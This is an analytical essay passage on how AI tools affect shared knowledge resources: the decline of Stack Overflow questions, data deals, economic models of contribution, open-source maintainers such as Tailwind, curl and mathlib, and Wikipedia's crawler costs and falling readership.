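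The number of questions on Stack Overflow had fallen by almost half from its peak before ChatGPT existed. Many programmers blame moderators who closed questions quickly and were curt with beginners. ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) quotes an engineering chief who describes years of gatekeeping. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* adds that Stack Overflow had stopped innovating, and that programmers had turned to video and, from about 2020, to Discord and Telegram groups, where asking questions was more relaxed.

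Between the peak and ChatGPT's release, the monthly count of questions fell by an average of about 11,300 a year. If that decline had continued, the site would have received about 66,000 questions in September 2026. If anything, this projection exaggerates the older decline, because it starts from the best month ever. Moderation does not explain the rest of the drop, because it did not suddenly become harsher in the winter of 2022. Three of del Rio-Chanona's four comparison sites belong to the same network and have similar voting and moderation, but they did not fall in the same way. Moderation may still have sped up the collapse, since people who disliked asking on the site left as soon as they had an alternative.

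The timing also fits the spread of AI tools. The share of surveyed developers who use them rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The company recruits many respondents through its own site, so the survey tends to miss people who have left. The number of responses also fell, from 89,184 in 2023 to 30,903 in Stack Overflow (2026).

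### Which questions disappeared

The archive loses little if people now ask chatbots only what they could have found in a manual. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested this using readers' votes and found no fall in the share of poorly rated questions. This suggests that good and bad questions declined together, though votes are a crude measure of difficulty.

Han and colleagues used an AI model, which they checked against human judges, to grade 54,600 Python questions as basic, intermediate or advanced. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions had fallen from about a third to 6.7%, and the share of advanced ones had risen from 15% to 53.8%. Basic questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, on which models had plenty of training data. Across 30 programming languages, the number of questions was about 80% below its earlier trend, and the most popular languages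 lost the most.

The number of advanced questions can fall even as their share rises. Of every 100 questions, 15 used to be advanced. If 80 of the 100 disappear and 53.8% of the remaining 20 are advanced, about 11 advanced questions are left. The drop is much larger in the raw monthly counts, which include the older decline. There, the same shares imply a fall from about 16,400 advanced questions in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025. Both estimates are rough because they apply Python's shares to other languages, but the archive is gaining fewer advanced questions as well as fewer easy ones.

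People still bring new subjects to the site. The share of questions about OpenAI's programming interface rose from 0.008% to 0.150%, and Kim and colleagues found that regular answerers increasingly asked about novel topics. Kim's team also found that members who had mainly asked questions in the year before ChatGPT began to ask less and answer more. Their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. Members who had mainly answered questions wrote fewer answers but had more of them accepted.

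Some of that shift may come from how researchers sorted users. People selected because 80% of their posts in one year were questions will tend to post a more even mix of questions and answers the next year, whatever happens in between. The sorting does not explain why the new answers read like ChatGPT's. Fewer people are writing answers from experience, and some of the new answerers seem to be passing on what a chatbot told them.

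### Data deals and the users' protest

Stack Overflow's owner now also earns income from deals with AI companies. In 2024 it announced a partnership that gives OpenAI access to its content, which OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* presents as a source of vetted, accurate data. It also has deals with Google Cloud and Microsoft. Since the licence already lets anyone copy the posts, AI companies are presumably paying for quick, reliable access and fewer disputes over attribution.

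IEA reports that Stack Overflow's revenue was $115 million in the year to March 2025, and that it grew by 17% in a year when visits fell by 40%. In February 2026 Stack Overflow and the internet company Cloudflare began charging AI crawlers for access. This is a mild form of enclosure, because people can still read the site for free.

None of this money goes to the people who wrote the answers, and some of them objected. Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* quotes a user called Ben, who tried to delete his best answers. The site does not allow that for popular accepted answers, so he replaced them with a protest message. Moderators restored the text within an hour and suspended him for seven days. According to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024), the moderators said that posts are part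 of a collective work and that authors may remove them only in exceptional cases.

The moderators' objection to deletion was reasonable, because other contributors' comments and corrections depend on the answers, and later readers lose them too. The protesters' complaint was also reasonable, because they had agreed to share their work with anyone who credited them, and a chatbot that draws on thousands of posts seldom names their authors. But deletion would have achieved little, since copies of the archive were already in circulation.

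This is withholding in the strict sense, but nobody has measured how common it was. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (2024) noted that researchers had hardly studied how contributors respond when companies openly use their work to build commercial models. Weekly posts had fallen to about 30,000 by May 2024, half the level of two years earlier, so the OpenAI deal cannot have caused that part of the decline.

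### Gans's model

The economist Joshua Gans argues that AI trained on people's answers is unlikely to run out of them, and may even improve them. His model starts with a free-rider problem, in which people who could answer a question often wait because somebody else might.

In the model, an answered question is worth *V* to users in general. Each potential contributor cares about this to some degree, and so gets *αV* (with *α* below 1) no matter who answers. Someone who answers personally also gets a reward *u*, such as reputation, and bears a cost with two parts: *C*, the general difficulty of the question, and *c*, which differs from person to person. The site shows the question to one randomly chosen contributor at a time. If that person passes, the next one sees it after a delay, which shrinks the value of an answer by a factor *δ*. People answer if their own *c* is no higher than a threshold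 *ĉ*, at which answering and waiting are equally good:

*αV* + *u* − (*C* + *ĉ*) = *αV* × *δF* / (1 − *δ*(1 − *F*))

Here *F* is the chance that the next person has a cost below the threshold and so answers. The left side is the return to answering, and the right side is the value of leaving the question to others.

Gans then adds an AI that answers the easiest questions immediately and for free. Only harder questions reach the site, so the next person is less likely to be able to answer. This makes waiting less attractive, so people answer questions they would have left to others. For example, suppose *αV* is 0.8, *u* is 0.2, *C* is 0.3 and *δ* is 0.9, and personal costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without AI, people answer if their cost is below about 0.19. If AI handles everything up to 0.1, the threshold rises to about 0.25. Gans finds that people and AI together cover a wider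 range of questions than people did alone.

The same equation implies that people answer less often. In the example, the chance that a given contributor answers falls from 19% to 15%, because AI has taken the questions between 0 and 0.1. The fall does not depend on these numbers. Someone at the new, higher threshold gains less from answering, so waiting must be worth less too, and in the model that happens only if other people are less likely to answer. Gans concludes that the stock of training data grows, but he counts the questions that AI handles, and a private answer from a model adds no human knowledge to the archive.

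Han and colleagues' results fit the first half of the model well, since easy questions went first and the remaining questions became harder. The model does less well on quantity, because it follows one question at a time and takes *V* and *u* as fixed, but an answer is worth less to its author when fewer people will read it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions, and suggest that answers now bring less visibility. However, Kim and colleagues found that regular answerers have more of their answers accepted than before, so the reward for each answer may not have fallen for everyone.

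Gans anticipates several of these problems. He writes that *u* could fall if fewer users hand out reputation points, or if people dislike giving free material to commercial AI companies, and that training data and quality could then suffer. He also warns that a site funded by advertising might lose too many visitors to cover its costs, and that AI companies might then have to help fund it. Something like this has happened through data deals, but they support the site's owner and do not raise *u*.

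Gans finds that paying contributors directly, the obvious remedy, works less well than one might hope. Payment makes everyone more willing to answer, so each person has more reason to leave the question to somebody else. An AI company that pays for answers would therefore pay for only some of the worthwhile ones.

### Whether AI companies damage their own supply

In Gans's model, the loss of human answers does no harm if AI has learned to answer every question. But software keeps changing, and an archive from 2022 doesn't cover a program released in 2026. Cornelißen considers it an open question whether models can learn enough about new software from its documentation and code.

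Another worry is that models lose information when they are trained on text written by other models, an effect known as model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, compares it to photocopying a photocopy. Suppose, in the paper's example, that 1% of people wear red hats and everyone else wears blue. A random sample of 20 people has an 82% chance of containing no red hats, and a model trained on such a sample will describe only blue ones. If its output goes onto the web and halves the share of red hats there, the next sample of 20 has a 90% chance of missing them, and after enough rounds they disappear.

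The usual reply is that developers have no reason to train this way, because they still have the old human text and can mix it with newer material. If half of every training set came from the original text, red hats would on average make up at least 0.5% of each set, however many rounds went by. IEA cites a follow-up paper from 2025 that found harm even from small proportions of machine-made text, so the theoretical argument is unsettled. The reply has held up in practice so far, since new models have kept improving for years after machine-written text began to spread across the web.

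Mixing preserves only what people have already written, so companies use private sources to replace what people no longer write in public. Burden and colleagues describe how companies pay people to judge and correct a model's outputs, and how those with many users also get this work for free by asking whether an answer was good or which of two is better. Users' conversations can also become training data. When a programmer tells a chatbot that its first fix failed and its second worked, the conversation contains much of what a Stack Overflow page used to contain.

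*The Paradox of Reuse in 2026* (2026) calls this a "quasi-enclosure". Effort that might have gone into a common pool now goes into private ones, though the old archive remains open, and companies offer the results back to the public as a heavily subsidised club good. In a way, programmers still help one another through the model, without knowing it. *Coding Alone?* reports a related pattern on GitHub, where developers' output is now less closely tied to taking part in public discussion.

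Newcomers lose the most from this arrangement. Established companies have their users' conversations and large stores of text collected before 2022, while a new company or a university has only the public web. Burden and colleagues compare the pre-2022 text to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which is prized for sensitive instruments because it is free of fallout. They suggest requiring holders of such data to share it through a trusted body, which would charge fees and pass some of the money to the main contributors.

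Hardin's arithmetic applies here to the AI companies rather than the programmers. Suppose there are five companies, and answering a question privately is worth 10 in fees and data to the company that does it. If the same exchange were public, it would be worth 3 to each of the five as training material. The company that answers privately gains 10 and loses 3, while the five together lose 15. Each company does best by drawing questions away from the public site, though all would be better off if the questions stayed there. These numbers are invented, and if private conversations are much more useful for training than public pages, the companies lose nothing overall.

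Stack Overflow denies that it is dying. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community writes that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, while developers also reported asking harder questions and coming to check what AI had told them. The reply is fair about the existing archive, which more people may now use through chatbots than ever visited the site, but it does not address the shortage of new questions. The company is trying to address that shortage with Stack Overflow for Agents, a service in test since the summer of 2026 where AI agents share solutions and verify one another's. An agent that has just fixed a fault in new software could supply the kind of information the archive now lacks,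 if its user allows it to post.

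## Open-source software and shared mathematical code

Open-source software is code that programmers publish for others to use and change, and most modern programs contain some of it. An AI agent that builds a website combines many open-source packages, and its user may never learn which ones. Code is not rival, so the extra use does not harm it. But the people who maintain a package have limited time, and many of them earn money or a reputation through contact with users, and agents make that contact unnecessary.

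### What the licences ask for

An open-source licence lets anyone use and modify the code on certain conditions. A very common condition is attribution, which means that every copy must include the licence and the author's name and copyright notice. Some licences, such as the GNU General Public License, also require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the changes on the same terms.

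A coding model can reproduce a programmer's code without its copyright information or licence terms. In 2022 a group of programmers sued OpenAI, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, over the coding assistant Copilot. They alleged that the companies had trained Copilot on every public project on GitHub, and gave examples in which it produced almost verbatim copies of their code without the licence terms. They relied on a section of the 1998 US Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing copyright information from a work.

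According to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* (2024), the trial judge dismissed this claim because the programmers had not shown that the tools were likely to produce work identical to theirs. He then let them appeal before the rest of the case finished. Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that few AI questions had reached an appeals court in this way.

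On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled against the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). The three judges accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of harm, but held that Copilot creates a new work that never contained copyright information, rather than removing that information from an existing copy. They in effect compared Copilot to someone who writes out a page from memory without naming the author, not someone who tears the title page out of a book. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* as a win for programmers, arguing that the suit had tried to stretch a narrow rule into a new source of liability.

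The ruling leaves open whether Copilot breaks the licences, and two claims for breach of contract remain in the lower court. Unlike the lawsuits over books and articles, the suit does not claim copyright infringement. The judges also refused to consider a separate argument about the "input" side of the system because the programmers had forfeited it. For now, a licence gives maintainers little power over a company whose model was trained on their code.

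### Tailwind's missing customers

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, by the economists Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), lists rewards that maintainers receive besides attribution: consulting work, sales of paid extras to people who already use the free package, and public recognition that helps their careers. Most of these begin when somebody reads the documentation, reports a bug or asks a question in public. In vibe coding, a programmer tells an AI agent what to build and lets it choose and connect the packages, so the programmer may do none of these things.

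Their main example is Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages. The company behind it, Tailwind Labs, sold website templates, which people discovered through the documentation. In January 2026 Willison quoted its chief executive, Adam Wathan, as saying that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by "close to 80%", although Tailwind was more popular than ever. PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue* reports that the company had just laid off three of its four engineers. That left three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee, according to The Decoder.

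If sales had simply followed visits, revenue would have fallen by only 40%. If both figures cover the same period, which Wathan does not say, each visit now brings in a third of what it used to. Tailwind Labs probably also lost sales because AI models can write the kind of template it was selling, and more visitors to the documentation would not have brought those sales back.

Wathan announced the layoffs while declining a volunteer's proposal to publish the documentation in a form that language models could read more easily. The documentation stayed public, so models could still read it.

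Tailwind has survived. On 9 September 2026, Wathan (2026) announced in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that Shopify, an e-commerce company that builds its own products with Tailwind, was taking over the team. By then the toolkit had more than 110 million installs a week. Realtime JSer.info's *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* (2026) adds that the free code keeps its permissive MIT licence, while the paid product will close to new customers. Tailwind's funding therefore now comes from one large user instead of many small buyers. This suits a package that a big company depends on, but most packages have no such patron.

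### A model of shrinking supply

Koren and colleagues built an economic model to ask what happens when the same thing affects every package. A developer in the model first pays to build a project without knowing how good it will be. Releasing it then costs a further amount *τ* for packaging, documentation and maintenance. Each user brings the developer a reward, and better packages attract more users, so developers release only projects above a certain quality. If *π* is the reward that all users together provide, the paper's preferred values give

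number of shared packages = *π* / 2*τ*

because the average released package has to earn twice what it costs to release. If the total reward is 200 and each release costs 1, there is room for 100 packages.

Users choose between working with a package directly and leaving it to an agent. If an agent is *ζ* times as productive as direct use, the share of users who choose it is

*v* = *ζ*^*θ* / (1 + *ζ*^*θ*)

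where *θ* measures how readily people switch. At *θ* = 3, half of users choose an agent that is exactly as good as direct use, and 70% choose one that is a third better. In the model's pessimistic case, people who work through agents bring the developer nothing. With 70% of users gone, the total reward falls from 200 to 60, and there is room for only 30 packages.

Agents also make new software cheaper to build, which has the opposite effect. But at 70% use they cut development costs by only about 12%, while the reward falls by 70%. The model's formulas then give the following changes.

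| | Only developers use agents | 70% of all users work through agents |
|---|---|---|
| New projects | +16% | −74% |
| Packages that developers share | no change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

In the first column, Koren and colleagues answer the common objection that open source appears to be growing. They cite research that links AI use to a 3.6% rise in developers' code contributions, and they note that programmers are adding more and more code to public GitHub projects. The model also implies growth early in adoption, when developers have the tools but users still visit the projects. The number of projects is a poor measure of useful supply, since only 10.3 million of the roughly 125 million projects on GitHub have ever received a star, the site's equivalent of a "like". A better measure is the number of packages that other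 software relies on, and the paper does not show that this has begun to fall. Its evidence of harm consists mainly of Tailwind and the decline of Stack Overflow.

The fall in shared packages follows directly from the assumption that agent users bring no reward. The loss to users is less certain because it depends on how much agents help them. With the paper's values, having an agent available makes each package about 1.5 times as useful. At the paper's value of 1.5 for *θ*, which measures how easily one package replaces another, users would break even with 70% fewer packages if an agent made each package about 2.2 times as useful. The estimate of 1.5 times as useful rests on experiments in which earlier coding assistants raised productivity by 26% to 56%. In the same paper, the best score on a test of real GitHub problems rises from 2% in 2024 to 74% by early 2026, so the true gain could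 well be higher now.

The model also keeps *τ* fixed. If AI took over most of the work of documenting and maintaining a package, so that *τ* fell by 70% as well, the number of shared packages would not change.

### Paying for use through agents

Koren and colleagues want to pay open-source maintainers without slowing the adoption of AI. They propose a "Spotify for open source", in which AI companies would give maintainers a share of subscription income based on how often agents use each package. Agents already record which packages they load, so the companies would mostly need to agree on terms and let someone audit the figures.

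The payments would have to be large. When 70% of users work through agents, the reward per user can fall by only about 11% before developers start fewer projects than they did without AI, so an agent user must bring in at least 84% of what a direct user does. If agent users brought in nothing, maintainers would need at least 84% of their income from sources that do not depend on how people use the software, such as grants and contracts with large companies.

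Organisations already contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' working time. Koren and colleagues consider this kind of support well short of what many projects would need. An AI company also gains little by paying first, because it would bear the cost of maintaining packages that its competitors use too, just as a herder who kept a cow off Hardin's pasture would leave more grass for the others. A scheme that covered all the large companies would remove that problem.

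### curl and the cost of good bug reports

Agents in the model deprive maintainers of bug reports, but curl has had the opposite problem. Curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The project used to pay people who found security flaws, and in 2025 it received a stream of reports that chatbots had made up, describing functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. The share of reports that identified a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026) ("curl resumes accepting vulnerability reports after a month's break").

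Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, asked people to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site for Linux users, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Offenders he banned could open a new account the next day. On 1 February 2026 he ended the payments.

The made-up reports had almost disappeared by spring, but the total number of reports kept rising. In May, Willison quoted Stenberg as saying that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15% to 16%. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of recent reports, and that they were typically accurate.

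Accurate reports take longer to deal with than nonsense. In his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says each one takes hours or days. He told his mailing list that about ten reports arrived every day during one bad week that month (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). Even at three hours each, ten reports a day would fill nearly four people's working days.

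The curl project can't ignore the vulnerability reports it receives, because the flaws are real and some of the maintainers sell support to customers who expect secure software. If curl declines to register a genuine vulnerability in the public catalogue, somebody else can have it registered. So the maintainers have limited submissions. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, a month they called the "summer of bliss". They also now allow each contributor only two open proposals for code changes at a time, after a steep rise in AI-assisted proposals that some contributors did not seem to understand.

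Since 26 October, curl's maintainers have also asked people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a weakness, but sees no way to avoid it. Serious flaws remain private until the maintainers have dealt with them.

AI has still improved curl. According to *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), a copy of one of Stenberg's posts, AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. The difficulty is who does the work. In November, Anthropic scanned curl's code for free at the project's request and sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) sorts them as follows.

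| Result of the maintainers' check | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| No bug | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 |

The last of these advised the maintainers to replace correct code with a version that would have created the flaw it described. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but for most problems someone still had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still open. Stenberg noted that users had never run into most of these problems, and said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

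For curl, AI has raised *τ*, the cost of keeping a project public, at least so far. AI-written fixes help less than one might expect because maintainers spend most of their time deciding whether a report matters. Stenberg finds that once they have confirmed a problem, the fix is usually quick. Anthropic paid for the scan, which it can repeat on thousands of projects, and curl's maintainers judged the findings. To leave maintainers better off, a company could have its own staff sort the findings first and send only the ones that affect users, with a tested patch and a short explanation.

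### Reviewers at mathlib

Volunteers write and maintain mathlib, a large shared library of mathematical definitions and theorems in Lean, and AI developers use it to train systems that write proofs. Lean checks whether each proof is correct, so a made-up theorem cannot enter mathlib the way a made-up bug report entered curl's queue. But Lean cannot check whether a definition is general enough for others to build on, or whether a short proof would serve readers better than a long one, so reviewers with limited time have to decide.

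In February 2026, contributor Snir Broshi suggested a public list of everything mathlib still lacked. In the forum discussion *TODO lists*, Broshi (2026) mentioned 981 theorems from a well-known list and 346 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, doubted that advertising the contest problems would help. The library includes solutions to such problems as model answers, and he feared the list would "open the door for people to use AI to write crappy solutions".

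This is withholding on a very small scale, since Buzzard wanted to keep back a list of jobs, not any mathematics. AI was only one of his reasons. He also pointed out that mathlib's maintainers disagree about what belongs in it, so somebody might spend days on an item from the list and then learn that nobody wanted it. He did not object to all lists, and linked to his own list of about a thousand definitions that he thinks current research needs. He was worried about problems that are easy to attempt in bulk and tedious to review.

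Curl's maintainers had the same shortage of reviewing time and chose to publish more, hoping that outsiders would share the work. Outsiders can more easily help with a security flaw, which many programmers can test, than with judging how general a theorem should be. Broshi dropped the contest problems from his proposal and posted a first batch of missing items on mathlib's GitHub page the same evening.

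Another contributor suggested sending contest solutions to a separate project. Joseph Myers replied that mathlib would then lose the main benefit of accepting them. When reviewers examine a solution, they look for general results in it and expect the author to add those to the library first, where everyone can use them. An AI company can likewise check a proof in Lean without adding anything to mathlib, and unless someone adds the general results, the next person who needs them has to prove them again.

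## Wikipedia: free text, costly traffic and fewer visitors

Volunteers write Wikipedia's articles without pay, and the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers, mostly with money that readers donate. The text has a Creative Commons licence with the same terms as Stack Overflow's, so AI companies may copy every article. Copying doesn't use up the articles, but server capacity, engineers' working hours and the time volunteers spend checking one another's edits are rival resources, meaning that one use leaves less for others. Crawlers use server capacity and engineers' time, and volunteers spend time checking text from chatbots.

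### What the crawlers cost

Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* reports that downloads of pictures, video and other media from the Wikimedia Foundation's sites used 50% more bandwidth in spring 2025 than in January 2024. The increase came largely from programs that collect openly licensed images for AI models, according to a Foundation post reprinted in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers. *Robots all the way down*, by the blogger jsr6720, quotes the post's finding that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. On those figures, the average bot view causes about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as the average human view.

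The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* explains why. The Foundation has two main data centres and five smaller ones that keep copies of recently opened pages. Most people read the same popular articles, so a nearby centre can usually send them a copy. Crawlers also open articles that hardly anyone reads, and those requests go through to a main data centre. The system can absorb sudden surges in readers, such as the one when the Vatican announced Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, but steady crawling leaves less capacity for them.

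This is overload, and engineers' time seems scarcer than money. Internet hosting cost the Foundation about $3.5 million in the year to June 2025, less than 2% of its revenue, but its reliability team constantly had to block crawlers before they slowed the site for readers. The Foundation still cites crawlers when it asks for donations. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026) reports that critics of the December appeal pointed to those reserves, while the Foundation cited the continuing costs of infrastructure, security and automated traffic. The critics are right that bandwidth alone could not justify the appeal.

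### Where the readers went

In October 2025 the Foundation said that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024. According to the Pew Research Center, the Foundation attributed the fall to generative AI and to AI summaries in search results. Pew also counted more than 88 billion views by bots in 2025. In its draft plan for 2026–27, published in April 2026, the Foundation calls the decline "a structural shift" and says that nearly 90% of visitors had historically come through Google (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026). According to a May summary in The Signpost (2026), one target in the plan is to keep the drop in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December.

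Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Foundation's board, doubts that AI is the main cause. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026) writes that page views on all Wikimedia sites fell from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, while the number of internet users grew by 83%. He thinks that younger people scroll through fragments and seldom look anything up, and he calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". But his totals partly support the Foundation. If the 8% fall held for the whole of 2025, page views in 2024 were about 192 billion, so nearly all of the nine-year decline came in the last year. His argument fits the earlier period better, when billions of people came online but Wikipedia's readership did not grow. He also suspects that some of the remaining page views come from crawlers the Foundation has failed to detect.

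Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan of the University of Washington isolated one cause, the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. Google switched them on for American users in May 2024 but did not bring them to Germany or France until 2025. For about half a million articles that exist in both English and German, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared visits from search engines before and after May 2024. The average English article went from 4,222 such visits a month to 3,559, a fall of 15.7%. Its German counterpart fell by 10.8%, from 624 to 557. As in the Stack Overflow comparison, the next step is to remove whatever affected both editions, here by dividing one change by the other:

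0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945

That leaves a fall of about 5.5% in English search visits, which the researchers attribute to AI Overviews. The same comparison with French gives 4.8%. When they repeated the test with a false start date in March 2024, they found no significant effect, so English was not already falling behind.

The researchers put the loss at about 100 million visits a month, or 1.2 billion a year. This is far less than the 15 billion or so page views that an 8% annual fall implies, although one lost visit can mean several lost page views. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole effect came from American readers, their search visits fell by about 13%. Google was adding other countries during the same months, so the true American figure is probably lower. The study ends in December 2024 and does not cover people who switched from search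 engines to chatbots.

The estimate has already changed once. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a paper from May, cites it as about 15%. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure. Google generally answers that its summaries help people search and send them to useful pages through links. Pew found that Wikipedia is one of the three sites these summaries cite most often, so it should be among the sites that gain most from the links, but its English search visits still fell.

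### From readers to editors and donors

404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the Foundation fears fewer visits will lead to fewer volunteers and donors. According to Henner, readers become contributors when they notice a mistake and click "edit", and donation banners raise money only if people see them. Editors also keep going because they know people read their work, and people who read it through a chatbot do not appear in any count the editors can see.

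In its draft plan, the Wikimedia Foundation estimates that 1.5 billion people read its sites each month, that 7.7 million of them (0.51%) donate and that 273,000 (0.02%) edit. If those proportions stayed fixed, losing 8% of readers would mean about 616,000 fewer donors and 22,000 fewer editors. The real loss would probably be smaller, because readers who only want a date and get it from Google were never very likely to edit or donate.

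So far the data support some of the fears more than others. The table combines Henner's figures with the Foundation's tax return (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026) and the accounts of its German chapter, Wikimedia Deutschland, which collects donations in Germany.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views a year, 2016 and 2025 | 194 billion | 177 billion | −9% |
| New registrations a month, 2016 and 2025 | 317,000 | 202,000 | −36% |
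| Number of edits, 2016 to 2025 | | | +37% |
| Foundation's net assets, June 2024 and June 2025 | $271.6 million | $296.6 million | +9% |
| German chapter's payments to the Foundation, 2024 and 2025 | €9.7 million | €10.7 million | +10% |

New registrations fell 36%, four times as steeply as page views. If a fixed share of visits led to a registration, the loss of readers would explain only about 9 of those 36 percentage points. Something else has discouraged newcomers, and volunteers were complaining about a shortage of new administrators long before chatbots appeared. Edits have still grown, so Wikipedia is keeping going with fewer newcomers. Henner regards this as a risk because each experienced editor who leaves is harder to replace.

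Donations have not fallen. The Foundation had record revenue in the year to June 2025 (The Signpost, 2025), up $20 million according to Beutler Ink's *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might*. That year ended before the Foundation reported its loss of readers, so it is a weak test of whether losing readers reduces donations. The German payments, which cover all of 2025, also rose. Fundraisers may be getting more money from fewer readers, which can work for a while.

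Studies of editing after ChatGPT's release have found little effect. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared editor numbers in many languages before and after the launch and found a significant difference in only five. ChatGPT was not officially available in three of those, Russian, Uzbek and Vietnamese, so something else probably caused the difference there. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) separated articles that resemble ChatGPT's output from those that do not. Edits and views hardly changed for the similar articles but rose for the dissimilar ones, so the gap between the two groups comes from growth that the similar articles missed. Surveying this research in October 2026, *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the effects on readership as mixed and those on editing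 as muted.

The contrast with Stack Overflow makes sense, because programmers had to post their questions there to get help, and chatbots removed that need. Nobody ever had to write an encyclopedia article to find something out, so Wikipedia's editors still have their reasons to write, at least until their audience shrinks enough to matter. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research in which Wikipedia's contributors responded to the size of their audience, but their own study does not measure editing. The studies of ChatGPT's launch also cannot show what happens after the steeper loss of readers in 2025.

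Chatbots affect volunteers more directly by producing text for them to check. Researchers have detected a growing share of AI-written text in new Wikipedia articles. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) contrasts language models with older editing tools, which programmers built to follow Wikipedia's rules. Text from a language model follows no such rules, so editors have to decide case by case what is acceptable, which makes it harder for new editors to take part. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) mentions research with a similar finding, that language models make it easier to begin editing but raise the standard contributions have to meet. Wikipedia could therefore lose new editors because of AI even if its readership did not fall.

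### Charging for the service

The Foundation's main remedy is Wikimedia Enterprise, a service it launched in 2021 for companies that use its content in bulk. Customers get fast, reliable access with contractual guarantees, and data that programs can read easily, including tables and references that ordinary crawlers tend to garble. In The Verge (2026), the Foundation's Lane Becker says it offers a version "tuned" for commercial users and AI companies.

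Google signed up in 2022. In January 2026 the Foundation announced agreements with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity without disclosing financial terms, according to MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines*. It did not name OpenAI or Anthropic, though customers may remain anonymous.

Wikimedia Enterprise reported revenue of $8.3 million for the year to June 2025, up from $3.4 million a year earlier, and a profit of $3.9 million. The revenue averages about $640,000 for each of its 13 commercial customers, but some were only trying the service or paying in kind, so the largest probably paid much more. The revenue was more than twice the Foundation's hosting bill but only 4% of its income. If the other 96% fell by 8%, the Foundation would lose about $16 million, about twice Enterprise's revenue.

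The Foundation's policy caps Enterprise at 30% of total revenue, so that most of the money still comes from small donors and no company gains leverage over the encyclopedia. If other income stayed the same, Enterprise revenue could grow about tenfold before reaching the cap.

Charging for the service but not the articles matches the distinction between rival goods, such as server capacity, and non-rival goods, such as text. A company that moves its heavy traffic from the public servers to the paid service covers a cost it used to leave to donors, much as users who benefited more contributed more in Ostrom's long-lived commons. Charging for the text would cover no such cost, would conflict with the licence, and would come too late, since the AI companies already have copies. Henner wants to add paid services that AI companies cannot easily build themselves, such as checking a claim against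 Wikipedia's sources or rating how reliable it is.

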